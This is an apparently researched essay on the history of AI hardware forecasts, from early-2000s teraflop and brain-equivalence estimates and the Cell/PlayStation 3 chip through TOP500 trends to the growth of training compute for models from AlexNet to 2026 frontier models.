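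He did not trust the result. He thought AI and the brain were so different in design that comparing their hardware was of little use, and he expected software to be the limiting factor. He also tried to estimate how much software would be needed. If 2 percent of the human genome is useful and 30 percent of that specifies the brain, the brain's design takes up about 5 megabytes. He translated this into roughly 25,000 functions for programmers to write, provided they knew exactly what they were doing. He rejected that comparison too, because an AI would not need the same parts as a brain.

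These estimates assume that people would design an AI's software by hand. An earlier strategy paper by Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed a "seed AI" that would start less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesign itself. Programmers would write the first version, and somebody would have to make sure there was a computer able to run it.

In August 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that any profitable business could already buy enough hardware to start developing an AI if it knew what it was doing, and that this had probably been true in 1995. Without that knowledge, a project would probably need substantially more hardware than a human mind contains. As an extreme case, he imagined a computer with the mass of the Moon, on which a programmer could start a single program that copied itself with occasional errors and let evolution produce an AI. A cheap teraflop would therefore let designers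 succeed with somewhat less understanding, but Yudkowsky could not say how much less.

### Objections about memory

James Rogers and Eugene Leitl, two regular contributors to these discussions, doubted that faster processors would help much. They made their case over the following months, though not in reply to Atkins's post, on the Extropians list and on SL4, a smaller list with many of the same members.

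Rogers (2001), in *Re: Human-level CPU power crossover date*, gave the example of a processor that can execute 10 operations per second but receives only 3 per second from memory, so it runs at 3. If engineers triple the processor's speed to 30 and the memory supplies 4, the system runs at 4, only a third faster than before. Rogers thought this was roughly the situation in 2001, with memory bandwidth growing at a tenth of the rate of processor speed.

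He supported this with benchmarks comparing an 800-megahertz Pentium III with a 1.5-gigahertz Pentium 4. The newer chip was much faster as long as the data fitted into its cache, the small, fast memory on the processor. With larger data sets, both chips spent their time waiting for main memory, and Athlons with better memory systems beat the Pentium 4 even at lower clock speeds. Rogers expected an AI to work on vast quantities of data, so clock speed would not matter for it.

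Leitl (2001), in *Re: Hawking on AI dominance*, wrote that current hardware was far too slow to implement AI, and dismissed another subscriber's idea of using a cluster of 125 processors. He also saw no point in attaching more processors to a single shared connection. He wanted large numbers of energy-efficient processors, each with its own memory, joined by very fast networks. In October he added that AI was pure number crunching, "though not floating point crunch", which would make teraflops the wrong measure. He was wrong about floating point, since neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions that computers usually carry out that way, but large AI systems today do combine many processors with fast memory and fast networks.

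Cell's designers were also worried about memory. *Introduction to the Cell multiprocessor*, by Kahle, Day and colleagues, lists it as the first major barrier to performance. In their example, an ordinary processor with eight 128-byte requests under way at once, each taking 1,024 cycles, receives only one byte per cycle, however fast it can calculate. To address this, they combined a conventional core with eight simpler ones, each with its own small memory and a unit that fetched data while the core calculated.

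### The hardware for HAL

Computer scientists had already asked how much hardware a thinking machine would need, using HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as their example. HAL can talk, see and plan. In the novel it becomes operational in January 1997, and that month MIT Press published *HAL's Legacy*, a collection of essays edited by the engineer David Stork. In his introduction, *HAL ORIGINS*, Stork cites the supercomputer designer David Kuck's view that engineers could soon build a computer of HAL's size and power.

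Stork put the requirement at a few hundred networked supercomputers, Garfinkel (1997) reported in *2001 Double Take*, but he did not specify which ones. The fastest supercomputer on the November 1996 TOP500 list sustained 368 gigaflops, and 300 of those would give about 10^14 FLOP/s, the same as Moravec's estimate for the brain. Three hundred machines like the general-purpose part of Deep Blue would give only 3.4 teraflops.

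Even so, Stork saw no chance of AI at HAL's level by 2001. Kuck wrote in the book that AI had "so far been a failure" under any general definition, a remark Boyd quotes in *Hal, the Computer*. The contributors disagreed about what was missing. Marvin Minsky thought researchers had neglected the general principles of learning and reasoning, Doug Lenat wanted to enter an enormous amount of common-sense knowledge by hand, and Kurzweil proposed copying the brain's design from detailed scans. All three lacked knowledge that a faster chip would not have supplied directly.

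### What AI programs used around 2001

The AI programs of the time could make little use of a teraflop. Chess programs stood to gain the most, because a faster computer can look further ahead and so plays better. But they worked almost entirely with whole numbers, while teraflops measure floating-point arithmetic, and better programming could make up for a good deal of computing power. In October 2002 the program Deep Fritz drew a match with world champion Vladimir Kramnik while running on eight ordinary PC processors. It examined about 3 million positions per second, one-fortieth of Deep Blue's average. Programmers wrote most of its chess knowledge by hand, so it involved hardly any training.

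Speech recognition had become a commercial product. AT&T used a system that understood six words, such as "collect" and "operator", from any caller. The system followed more than 40 years of research and saved the company an estimated $150 million a year, according to Garfinkel. Programs for personal computers recognized over 60,000 words, but at first the speaker had to pause between them. Later in 1997, Dragon Systems began selling a program that could follow continuous speech on a home PC.

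Such programs compared short slices of sound with stored statistical patterns. A recognizer might describe each hundredth of a second by 39 numbers and compare them with 10,000 patterns, using four operations per number. It would then need about 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s, less than a six-thousandth of a teraflop. Deriving the patterns from 20 passes over 100 hours of recordings would take around 10^15 FLOP.

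Neural networks were already reading handwritten digits by 2001. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues described LeNet-5, a network with 60,000 parameters that misread fewer than one digit in a hundred. Related systems read millions of bank checks a day. LeNet-5 used most of its parameters many times per image, so its training compute has to be estimated from its 340,000 connections. At six operations per connection, 20 passes through 60,000 training images took about 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP. A machine sustaining one teraflop would finish in two and a half seconds, whereas LeCun's single processor needed two to three days.

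Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal built a neural network that predicted the next word of a news article from the previous five. They published the idea in 2000 and a larger version in 2003, which was trained on 14 million words in five passes. Each prediction used about 10 million parameters, so training required roughly 4 × 10^15 FLOP and took three weeks on 40 processors. The model predicted words only modestly better than the best conventional method, which mostly counted short sequences of words and needed far less computation.

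| Program | Training compute (estimate) | Time at a sustained teraflop |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits, 1998 | 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP | 2.5 seconds |
| Speech recognizer, about 2000 | 10^15 FLOP | 20 minutes |
| Neural language model, 2003 | 4 × 10^15 FLOP | 70 minutes |

A one-teraflop machine could have trained Bengio's model more than 7,000 times in a year. Researchers used so little computing power partly because a laboratory typically owned only a few workstations, and a commercial program had to run on its customers' PCs. They would also have struggled to use more, because their data sets were small, and a much larger network trained on 60,000 images tends to memorize them instead of learning what digits look like. Hand-written rules don't improve when the computer gets faster. Few people in 2001 expected the same kind of network to keep improving just by becoming much bigger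 and learning from much more text.

### What became of Cell

The partners presented the chip in February 2005. The press release described nine cores, clock speeds above 4 gigahertz and, in many cases, ten times the performance of the latest PC processors (Sony Computer Entertainment, 2005). It called Cell a "supercomputer on a chip" but gave no figure in FLOP/s.

At 4 gigahertz, the eight simpler cores had a combined peak of 256 gigaflops at 32 bits, about a quarter of a teraflop. Kahle and colleagues recount that Sony first asked for 1,000 times the performance of the PlayStation 2, and the project settled on 100 times. The PlayStation 2's processor peaked at 6.2 gigaflops, so the official objective was about 620 gigaflops, lower than the publicity suggested.

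The PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006 for $499 or $599. Its Cell processor ran at 3.2 gigahertz with one of the eight simpler cores switched off, which let Sony use chips with a defect in one core. Its peak was about 205 gigaflops, or 34 times that of the Pentium 4 of March 2001. IBM engineers measured 201 gigaflops with all eight simpler cores on matrix multiplication, a regular task that suits such chips. Researchers who installed Linux on the console could use only six of these cores, which would have reached about 150 gigaflops at the same efficiency.

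Sony also advertised a total of two teraflops for the console. About 1.8 of those came from the graphics chip, mostly from circuits that could perform only fixed graphics operations and so could not have been used for an AI program.

Cell did better in supercomputers. Researchers at Berkeley Lab tested the design in 2006 and judged it better suited to scientific computing than ordinary processors with several identical cores. The original chip was slow at 64-bit arithmetic, where its eight simpler cores peaked at about 15 gigaflops, so IBM developed a version that was several times faster at that precision. In 2008 IBM put 12,960 of these chips into Roadrunner, a $100 million machine that simulated the aging of American nuclear weapons. As Moss recounts in *The PlayStation Supercomputer*, Roadrunner was the first computer to sustain a petaflop on Linpack. That works out to at most 77 gigaflops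 per Cell chip, since the machine's 6,480 conventional processors also contributed.

The console also gave small research groups cheap computing power. Gaurav Khanna, a physicist who simulated black holes, started with eight PlayStations and estimated that a conventional system would have cost ten times as much. The US Air Force built a cluster of 1,760 consoles for $2 million and rated it at 500 teraflops. The average of 284 gigaflops per console is more than a Cell could reach because the cluster also contained graphics processors. Folding@home, a project that simulated proteins on volunteers' machines, came closest to Kutaragi's "supersystem". It passed a petaflop in 32-bit arithmetic before Roadrunner did in 64-bit, and PlayStations supplied 74 percent of its speed.

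The chip had no successor. Programs had to be written specially for it, which discouraged game developers and companies that might have bought Cell servers, and Sony lost billions on the console. Khanna told Moss that a second generation had been planned with 32 of the simpler cores and four conventional ones, though he called his account of its cancellation hearsay. At 3.2 gigahertz, that chip would have peaked at about 920 gigaflops, close to the teraflop originally announced.

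### How the two forecasts turned out

The announcement overstated the chip's speed by a factor of five, and the console appeared eight months after the five-year period ended. Intel (2007) demonstrated a programmable 80-core chip that reached a teraflop, but did not sell it. Graphics cards for home computers passed a peak of one teraflop in 2008, so the forecast was only about two years early for consumer hardware in general.

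A project could make up for slower chips by buying more of them, so Yudkowsky's claim about hardware did not depend on a full teraflop per chip. At 150 gigaflops per console, 10^14 FLOP/s took 667 PlayStations, which cost about $333,000 at the lower price. That price was subsidized, because Sony was selling the consoles at a loss. Less than five years earlier, Eder had calculated $39.7 million for the same speed, though for complete PCs with much more memory. A medium-sized project could therefore afford enough consoles to match Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed by the end of 2006, within Yudkowsky's dates. Matching Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s would have cost $33 million, too much for a medium-sized project.

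Rogers's objection applies fully to this cluster. Each console had 256 megabytes of main memory, so all 667 had about 171 gigabytes, less than one five-hundredth of the 100 terabytes that Moravec considered necessary. They also had to exchange data over ordinary network cables, far more slowly than the cores inside one chip exchange it.

The comment in Atkins's post sets no date for the software, so it would be unfair to call it a failed prediction of AI by 2007. Its weakness is that nobody could tell from having enough hardware how long the software would take. In 2010 the Air Force cluster had five times Moravec's figure, and nobody knew how to turn it into a human-level AI.

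Eder did try to allow for the delay in a message of January 2003, quoted by LaTorra in *RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI*. He kept his break-even price of $3 million but now assumed that a brain was equivalent to 100 to 100,000 teraflops, so computers would have to cost between $30,000 and $30 per teraflop. He added seven years for people to put them to use, and took the result as the date of the singularity, when machines would begin to drive technological progress. The PlayStation 3, at about $2,400 per teraflop of peak speed, had passed the first price by 2006. NVIDIA's RTX 3080 graphics card passed the second in 2020, at a list price of $699 for nearly 30 teraflops. Eder's rule therefore gives dates from 2013 or earlier to 2027, a range due entirely to uncertainty about the brain's computing power.

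None of these calculations included the computation needed for training. The 667 consoles, running continuously at a combined 10^14 FLOP/s, would have needed about 12,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B.

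## How a teraflop became ordinary

The consumer chip of 2001 fell well short of a teraflop, but other machines soon made that speed common. The TOP500 list is the best record of this change because its compilers have used the same test since 1993. The test measures sustained speed at 64-bit precision, a much stricter measure than the 32-bit peak speeds that makers of consumer devices usually quote.

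### ASCI Red and ASCI White

Intel built the first teraflop computer, ASCI Red, for Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico under a $55 million contract. The US Department of Energy wanted to simulate the aging of its nuclear weapons rather than test them underground. In December 1996, engineers at an Intel plant in Oregon ran three-quarters of the machine (7,264 processors in 57 cabinets) and reached 1.06 teraflops, according to Sandia's *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*. The previous record was 0.368 teraflops.

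The complete machine had 9,072 Pentium Pro processors, a type Intel also sold for business PCs, and nearly 600 gigabytes of memory. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time* describes 84 cabinets covering 1,600 square feet. The machine's peak speed was 1.8 teraflops, so it cost about $31 million per teraflop. In an early test, 1,500 of the processors took 48 hours to simulate a comet one kilometer wide hitting the ocean.

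ASCI Red first appeared on the TOP500 in June 1997, at 1.068 teraflops, and led the list until 2000. New processors raised its sustained speed to 2.38 teraflops in 1999, and it stayed on the list for eight years, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. It was still one of the 500 fastest computers when Sandia retired it. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's ASCI Red, world's first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*, a Sandia researcher explained that the machine was still reliable, but it needed too much space, power and cooling, and newer technology gave more for the money. A newer computer in the same building ran at about 60 teraflops.

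In 2001 the fastest computer in the world was ASCI White, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It sustained 7.2 teraflops on 8,192 processors. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001*, it weighed 106 tons, and its more than 200 cabinets covered an area as large as two basketball courts. It had six terabytes of memory, ten times as much as ASCI Red had at first.

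### From 12 machines to 500

Strohmaier, Meuer and Dongarra (2001), in *17th Edition of TOP500 List of World's Fastest Supercomputers Released*, counted 12 systems that sustained more than a teraflop in June 2001, and 25 with a theoretical peak above that speed. Governments, universities and public research centers owned all 12. The fastest privately owned machine, which belonged to the brokerage Charles Schwab, ranked 20th with 0.795 teraflops.

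| List | Systems above one sustained teraflop | Speed needed to enter |
|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | 12 | 0.068 teraflops |
| June 2002 | 23 | 0.134 teraflops |
| November 2002 | 47 | 0.196 teraflops |
| June 2003 | 59 | 0.245 teraflops |
| November 2003 | 131 | 0.403 teraflops |
| June 2005 | 500 | 1.166 teraflops |

TOP500 (2002) already described teraflop systems as being in "widespread use" when its list included only 47 of them. TOP500 (2003) counted 59 the following June, but the correct number is 58, because the 59th system sustained only 0.997 teraflops.

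The number of teraflop systems more than doubled in the second half of 2003, largely because buyers no longer needed a purpose-built supercomputer. They could connect hundreds of ordinary PC or server processors into a cluster, as Eder had proposed for AI. The list had 93 clusters in November 2002 and 208 a year later, according to TOP500 (2003). Many of the buyers were companies, which owned one of the 47 teraflop systems in November 2002, four in June 2003 and at least 26 in November 2003. These companies included chip makers, oil prospectors, a Nestlé subsidiary and the film-effects studio Weta Digital.

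The figure of 131 is approximate. Thirteen of those clusters have the same score, 1.755 teraflops, although they range from 1,024 to 1,834 processors. The compilers probably credited them all with the result of one similar machine.

In June 2005, eight years after ASCI Red's debut, every system on the TOP500 list exceeded a teraflop. The slowest was about as fast as all 500 machines on the first list, in June 1993, combined. TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) notes that it would have ranked 299th six months earlier, so about 200 entries had been replaced in that time. The petaflop took longer to spread. Roadrunner passed it in 2008, and all 500 systems exceeded it 11 years later, in 2019.

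### Teraflops at home

Home computers reached a teraflop through their graphics cards. Games need the same simple calculation for millions of points on the screen, so a graphics chip contains hundreds or thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. AMD's Radeon HD 3870 X2 reached a peak of one teraflop at 32 bits in January 2008 by combining two chips on one card. In June AMD reached a teraflop with a single chip, on a card that cost $199.

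| Device | On sale | Launch price | Peak at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon HD 3870 X2, graphics card with two chips | January 2008 | $449 | 1.06 teraflops |
| Radeon HD 4850, graphics card with one chip | June 2008 | $199 | 1.0 teraflops |
| Asus G73, gaming laptop | Early 2010 | About $1,500 | 1.1 teraflops |
| PlayStation 4, game console | November 2013 | $399 | 1.84 teraflops |
| Samsung Galaxy S20, phone (US version) | March 2020 | $999 | About 1.2 teraflops |

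The first laptop and the first phone to reach a teraflop are harder to identify than the first card. A few laptops with two graphics chips passed a combined teraflop in 2009, before the Asus G73 did so with one. Phone makers seldom publish such figures, so the one for the Galaxy S20 is an outside estimate based on the number of arithmetic units in its Qualcomm chip and their clock speed. By the same method, a gaming phone from 2019 just reaches a teraflop.

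The PlayStation 4 was the first console to reach a teraflop with programmable hardware. Microsoft's Xbox One followed a week later with 1.31 teraflops for $499. Sony eventually sold more than 117 million PlayStation 4s, so by the late 2010s a teraflop was something ordinary households bought for entertainment.

None of these devices was a substitute for ASCI Red. The Radeon HD 4850 was five times slower at 64 bits, where it peaked at 0.2 teraflops. It also had only half a gigabyte of memory, so a simulation that filled ASCI Red's original 600 gigabytes would have needed more than 1,100 cards to hold it.

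In January 2015, NVIDIA presented the Tegra X1, a thumbnail-sized chip that drew less than 10 watts, and called it the first mobile chip to reach a teraflop. The company contrasted this with the 500,000 watts that ASCI Red had needed, not counting cooling. But the Tegra's teraflop was a peak speed at 16-bit precision. Its peak was half that at 32 bits and far lower at 64 bits, the precision at which ASCI Red had sustained a teraflop.

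A fairer date for when a home machine matched ASCI Red's speed is 2012. In June of that year, AMD released the Radeon HD 7970 GHz Edition, a $499 graphics card with a peak of 1.02 teraflops at 64 bits. A 2011 card had already passed that mark, but it used two chips. Since then, 64-bit speed has hardly improved on home cards, because games don't need it and chip makers use the space for other circuits. The RTX 5090, released in 2025, reaches only 1.6 teraflops at 64 bits, slightly below ASCI Red's original peak.

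### The price of a teraflop

How fast the price has fallen also depends on the precision. At 64 bits, a teraflop of peak speed cost $31 million with ASCI Red in 1997 and about $490 with the Radeon HD 7970 GHz Edition in 2012. Eder's PC cluster of 2002 fell in between, at $397,000 per teraflop. The price halved about once a year from 1997 to 2012, although the Radeon figure leaves out the rest of the computer. With an RTX 5090, a 64-bit teraflop costs about $1,200 at list price, more than twice as much as in 2012.

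The price of a teraflop at 32-bit precision fell from $199 with the Radeon HD 4850 to $19 with the RTX 5090, halving about every five years before adjusting for inflation. Two cards are weak evidence for a trend, especially since the first was a bargain and the second is a high-end model with 64 times as much memory.

Broader data show faster progress. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. In 2022 they found that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or slightly over two years for the processors that AI researchers typically used. A 2024 Epoch AI analysis found that AI hardware improved by around 30 percent a year at a fixed precision, which also means doubling in about two and a half years.

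AI developers gained more than this because they also switched to numbers with fewer bits. At NVIDIA's highest 4-bit figure, the RTX 5090 costs about 60 cents per teraflop. If a forecaster plots the price of a teraflop without fixing the precision, the trend will reflect both cheaper hardware and a change in what "teraflop" means.

### The list in November 2026

A computer now needs 2.857 petaflops to enter the TOP500, about 2,450 times the entry level of June 2005. But the list now changes little. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems in November, by far the fewest ever. The slowest machine on the June list had ranked 476th six months earlier, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), whereas in 2005 the slowest machine had ranked 299th six months earlier.

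The entry level doubled every year between 2001 and 2005. Since November 2020, when it was 1.32 petaflops, it has risen by about 14 percent a year. At that rate, every machine on the list would exceed an exaflop in about 45 years.

Companies that build AI data centers are buying much of the hardware that might otherwise have gone into new supercomputers. ITPro reports that, according to TOP500, memory and other components have become hard to get as the largest cloud companies dominate the market, though technical progress has not slowed. Growth has shifted to what TOP500 calls "AI factories".

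The slowdown began long before the AI boom, so the boom cannot explain all of it. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the slowdown to 2008 and attributes it mainly to the end of Dennard scaling. Until then, smaller transistors had needed proportionally less power, so engineers could make chips faster without making them hotter. Two years before ChatGPT appeared, TOP500 (2020) reported a flattening growth curve and what was then a record low number of new entries.

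The Top500 list is now a poor measure of AI capacity, partly because it leaves out most of the relevant machines. It has always depended on owners choosing to run the Linpack benchmark, and The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* describes it as the machines that "happened to submit benchmark results". A national laboratory gains prestige from a high rank, but an AI company would have to interrupt a cluster's paying work to run a test of 64-bit arithmetic that its models don't use.

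Even the AI machines that appear on the TOP500 list can rank lower than their usefulness for AI would suggest. Lux, a new American computer with more than 4,000 AMD chips, entered at number 14. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its speed as 317 petaflops at 64 bits, 20 exaflops at 8 bits and 40 exaflops at 4 bits. Lux is therefore up to 126 times as fast at the lower precisions used for AI as at the 64-bit precision used for the ranking.

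The gap is far larger for NVIDIA's B300, which is slow at 64-bit arithmetic. A company would need nearly 2,300 of these chips to enter the list, even if each chip ran Linpack at its full theoretical speed.

All 500 systems together sustain 19.57 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Microsoft's Eagle, which ranks seventh, sustained 561 petaflops with 14,400 NVIDIA H100 chips, or about 39 teraflops per chip. At that rate, about 500,000 H100s could match the whole list on Linpack. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI hardware equals more than 15 million H100s, about 30 times that number.

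## The growth of computing used to train AI

In 2012, four years after home graphics cards first reached a teraflop, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two such cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network that led much of the field to switch to neural networks. By 2025 the largest training runs used about a billion times as much computation. The price of a teraflop fell sharply over the same period, but by a far smaller factor.

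### From AlexNet to the largest runs of 2026

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters, on 1.2 million photographs using two NVIDIA GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card cost roughly $500 and had a peak speed of 1.6 teraflops at 32 bits. Training took five to six days. Epoch AI estimates the total at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, which a machine sustaining one teraflop would perform in 5.4 days. The two cards therefore averaged about one teraflop, or 31 percent of their combined peak. Cheap graphics cards let a graduate student carry out one of the largest training runs of the time. A few months earlier, Google had trained another image network on 1,000 computers with 16,000 processor cores, and Epoch AI estimates that this run took 6 × 10^17 FLOP, only slightly more than AlexNet.

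In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text. The company reported that training took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches the rule of six FLOP per parameter for each token. A one-teraflop machine would have needed about 10,000 years to do this. OpenAI used V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft had built. David Patterson and colleagues at Google and Berkeley later calculated that the run would have taken 10,000 of these chips about 15 days.

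OpenAI had reason to expect such a large run to produce a better model. Kaplan and colleagues had found earlier that year that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 percent. Lower error on ordinary text mattered because it went along with better translation, question answering and arithmetic, abilities that nobody had to program separately.

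OpenAI did not disclose the hardware or the total computation used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that the run used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Combined with those figures, Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP implies that the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed, which is plausible for a run of that size. A one-teraflop computer would have needed about 670,000 years to do the same computation.

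The largest training runs of 2025 with published compute estimates are those of Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In its database *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI currently estimates that Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. This is about 100 days' work for that cluster at 40 percent utilization. xAI trained Grok 4 at the same site, Colossus 1, which had the computing power of 200,000 H100s by February 2025, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run.

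Figures for 2026 are scarcer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reported Anthropic's statement that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP. That limit includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, pointed out that the statement described most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had speculated, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips, that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which quotes this guess, found no reliable estimates to check it against.

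| Model | Hardware | Length of run | Training compute | Origin of the total | Time at a sustained teraflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2 graphics cards | 5–6 days | 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP | Epoch AI estimate | 5.4 days |
| GPT-3, 2020 | About 10,000 V100s | About 15 days | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Disclosed by OpenAI | 10,000 years |
| GPT-4, 2023 | About 25,000 A100s | 90–100 days | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Epoch AI estimate | 670,000 years |
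| Grok 3, 2025 | 100,000 H100s | About 100 days, at 40 percent utilization | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI estimate | 11 million years |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Equivalent of up to 200,000 H100s | At least 73 days, at 40 percent utilization | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI estimate | 16 million years |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 10^27 FLOP | Greenblatt's speculation | 32 million years |

### How outsiders estimate a total

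An outsider can calculate a model's total training compute quite accurately if the developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. Few companies still publish these figures for their largest models. Developers occasionally announce the total directly, as Inflection AI did in 2023 when it said that Inflection-2 had taken 10^25 FLOP to train.

Without such figures, Epoch AI bases its estimate on the hardware and the length of the training run, as it did for GPT-4. For Mistral Large, a French model, it calculated how much chip time the known training cost would have bought from a cloud company. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred rough limits of 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP for the total computation.

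When even the cost is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median across tests. When Epoch AI checked the method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. The method doesn't work for models that reason at length before answering, because the extra inference raises their scores.

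Estimates of training compute can change substantially. Epoch AI first estimated GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of February 2025, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and later at 2.1 × 10^26, more than three times as much. It lowered its figure for Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov lowered an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the company's Opus 4 models. Our World in Data explains how such estimates can be graded as confident, likely or speculative. A company's report that it used 30,000 H100s for 45 days would support a confident estimate, a detailed leak a likely one, and a comparison with similar models only a speculative one.

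### Growth rates

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the first widely cited growth rate in 2018. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. They calculated a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program. That result depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its compute to generate training data by playing against itself. Epoch AI's table now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, only about 1,400 times AlexNet's total.

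The 2018 growth rate could not last. If it had, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have taken about 1.8 × 10^31 FLOP, roughly 36,000 times as much as Grok 4's training took.

In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who went on to found Epoch AI, examined 123 models going back to the 1950s. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in step with improvements in chips. After 2010 it doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. In 2024 Epoch AI confirmed the rate with three times as much data and recommended describing recent growth as four- to fivefold a year.

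The update also found that the computing used to train the ten largest models at any time had grown faster than this until around 2018, and 4.2-fold a year afterward. This is possibly because AI researchers had long used far less computing power than they could have bought. Once they saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly by adding graphics cards, but beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI wasn't confident in this explanation, and the date and size of the slowdown depend on which models one includes.

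As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 to later record models. Fourfold growth per year predicted 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, and fivefold growth predicted 3 × 10^25. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released that month, was about 2 × 10^25. The training compute of Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of December 2023, also fell between the predictions from the two rates. This is limited support for the rates, because the researchers chose them with these models already in the data. If they had used only models from before GPT-3, their range would have been threefold to sevenfold growth per year.

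Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The compute used in the largest training run has grown somewhat more slowly. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 and appeared five years later, which works out to 4.2-fold growth per year.

Extending the same check to December 2026 gives a largest run of 2.6 × 10^27 to 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. Greenblatt's guess for Mythos is well below the lower figure. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing it, but some evidence suggests that the largest runs have grown more slowly since early 2025. According to Transformer, OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, and companies have used a lot of their computing power for experiments to find better training methods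 before committing to a long run. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it much better than smaller competitors.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

The two best-documented ends of this history, AlexNet and GPT-4, show where the growth came from. GPT-4 took about 45 million times as much computation. Assuming that OpenAI trained it at 16 bits, as was usual by then, the increase breaks down as follows:

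| | AlexNet | GPT-4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | About 25,000 | 12,500-fold |
| Peak speed per chip at 32 bits | 1.6 teraflops | 19.5 teraflops | 12-fold |
| Further gain from 16-bit matrix circuits | None | 312 teraflops instead of 19.5 | 16-fold |
| Length of run | 5.5 days | 95 days | 17-fold |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 31 percent | 33 percent | 1.05-fold |

The number of chips matters far more than any other factor in this comparison, partly because AlexNet used only two. Epoch AI found that the factors contributed more evenly after 2018, when large clusters were already in use. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the combined growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. Utilization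 may also have improved by 10 percent a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models.

Rahman reports in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that the largest clusters with published details grew from 800 chips for a Google research project in 2016 to 16,384 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Grok 3 used six times as many chips months later.

Lower precision accounts for much of the gain in chip speed. The A100's matrix circuits for 16-bit numbers are 16 times as fast as its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Developers have since begun to train partly at 8 bits, which doubles the peak speed of an H100 and, by Nesov's figures, multiplies that of a Rubin chip by 4.4. Precision can't fall much further, because training becomes unstable well above the minimum of one bit per number.

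Longer training runs will also eventually stop helping. A company that starts a very long run commits itself to the chips and methods available at the time, and a competitor that starts later with better ones can finish first. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Training time for the leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a plausible range from 2025 to 2029. Annual growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold if other trends continued, though developers could make up the difference by buying even more chips.

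The growth can also be divided into higher spending and cheaper computation. Epoch AI's November update finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for about one quarter. The spending pays for the additional chips and longer runs listed earlier, so it isn't a separate cause.

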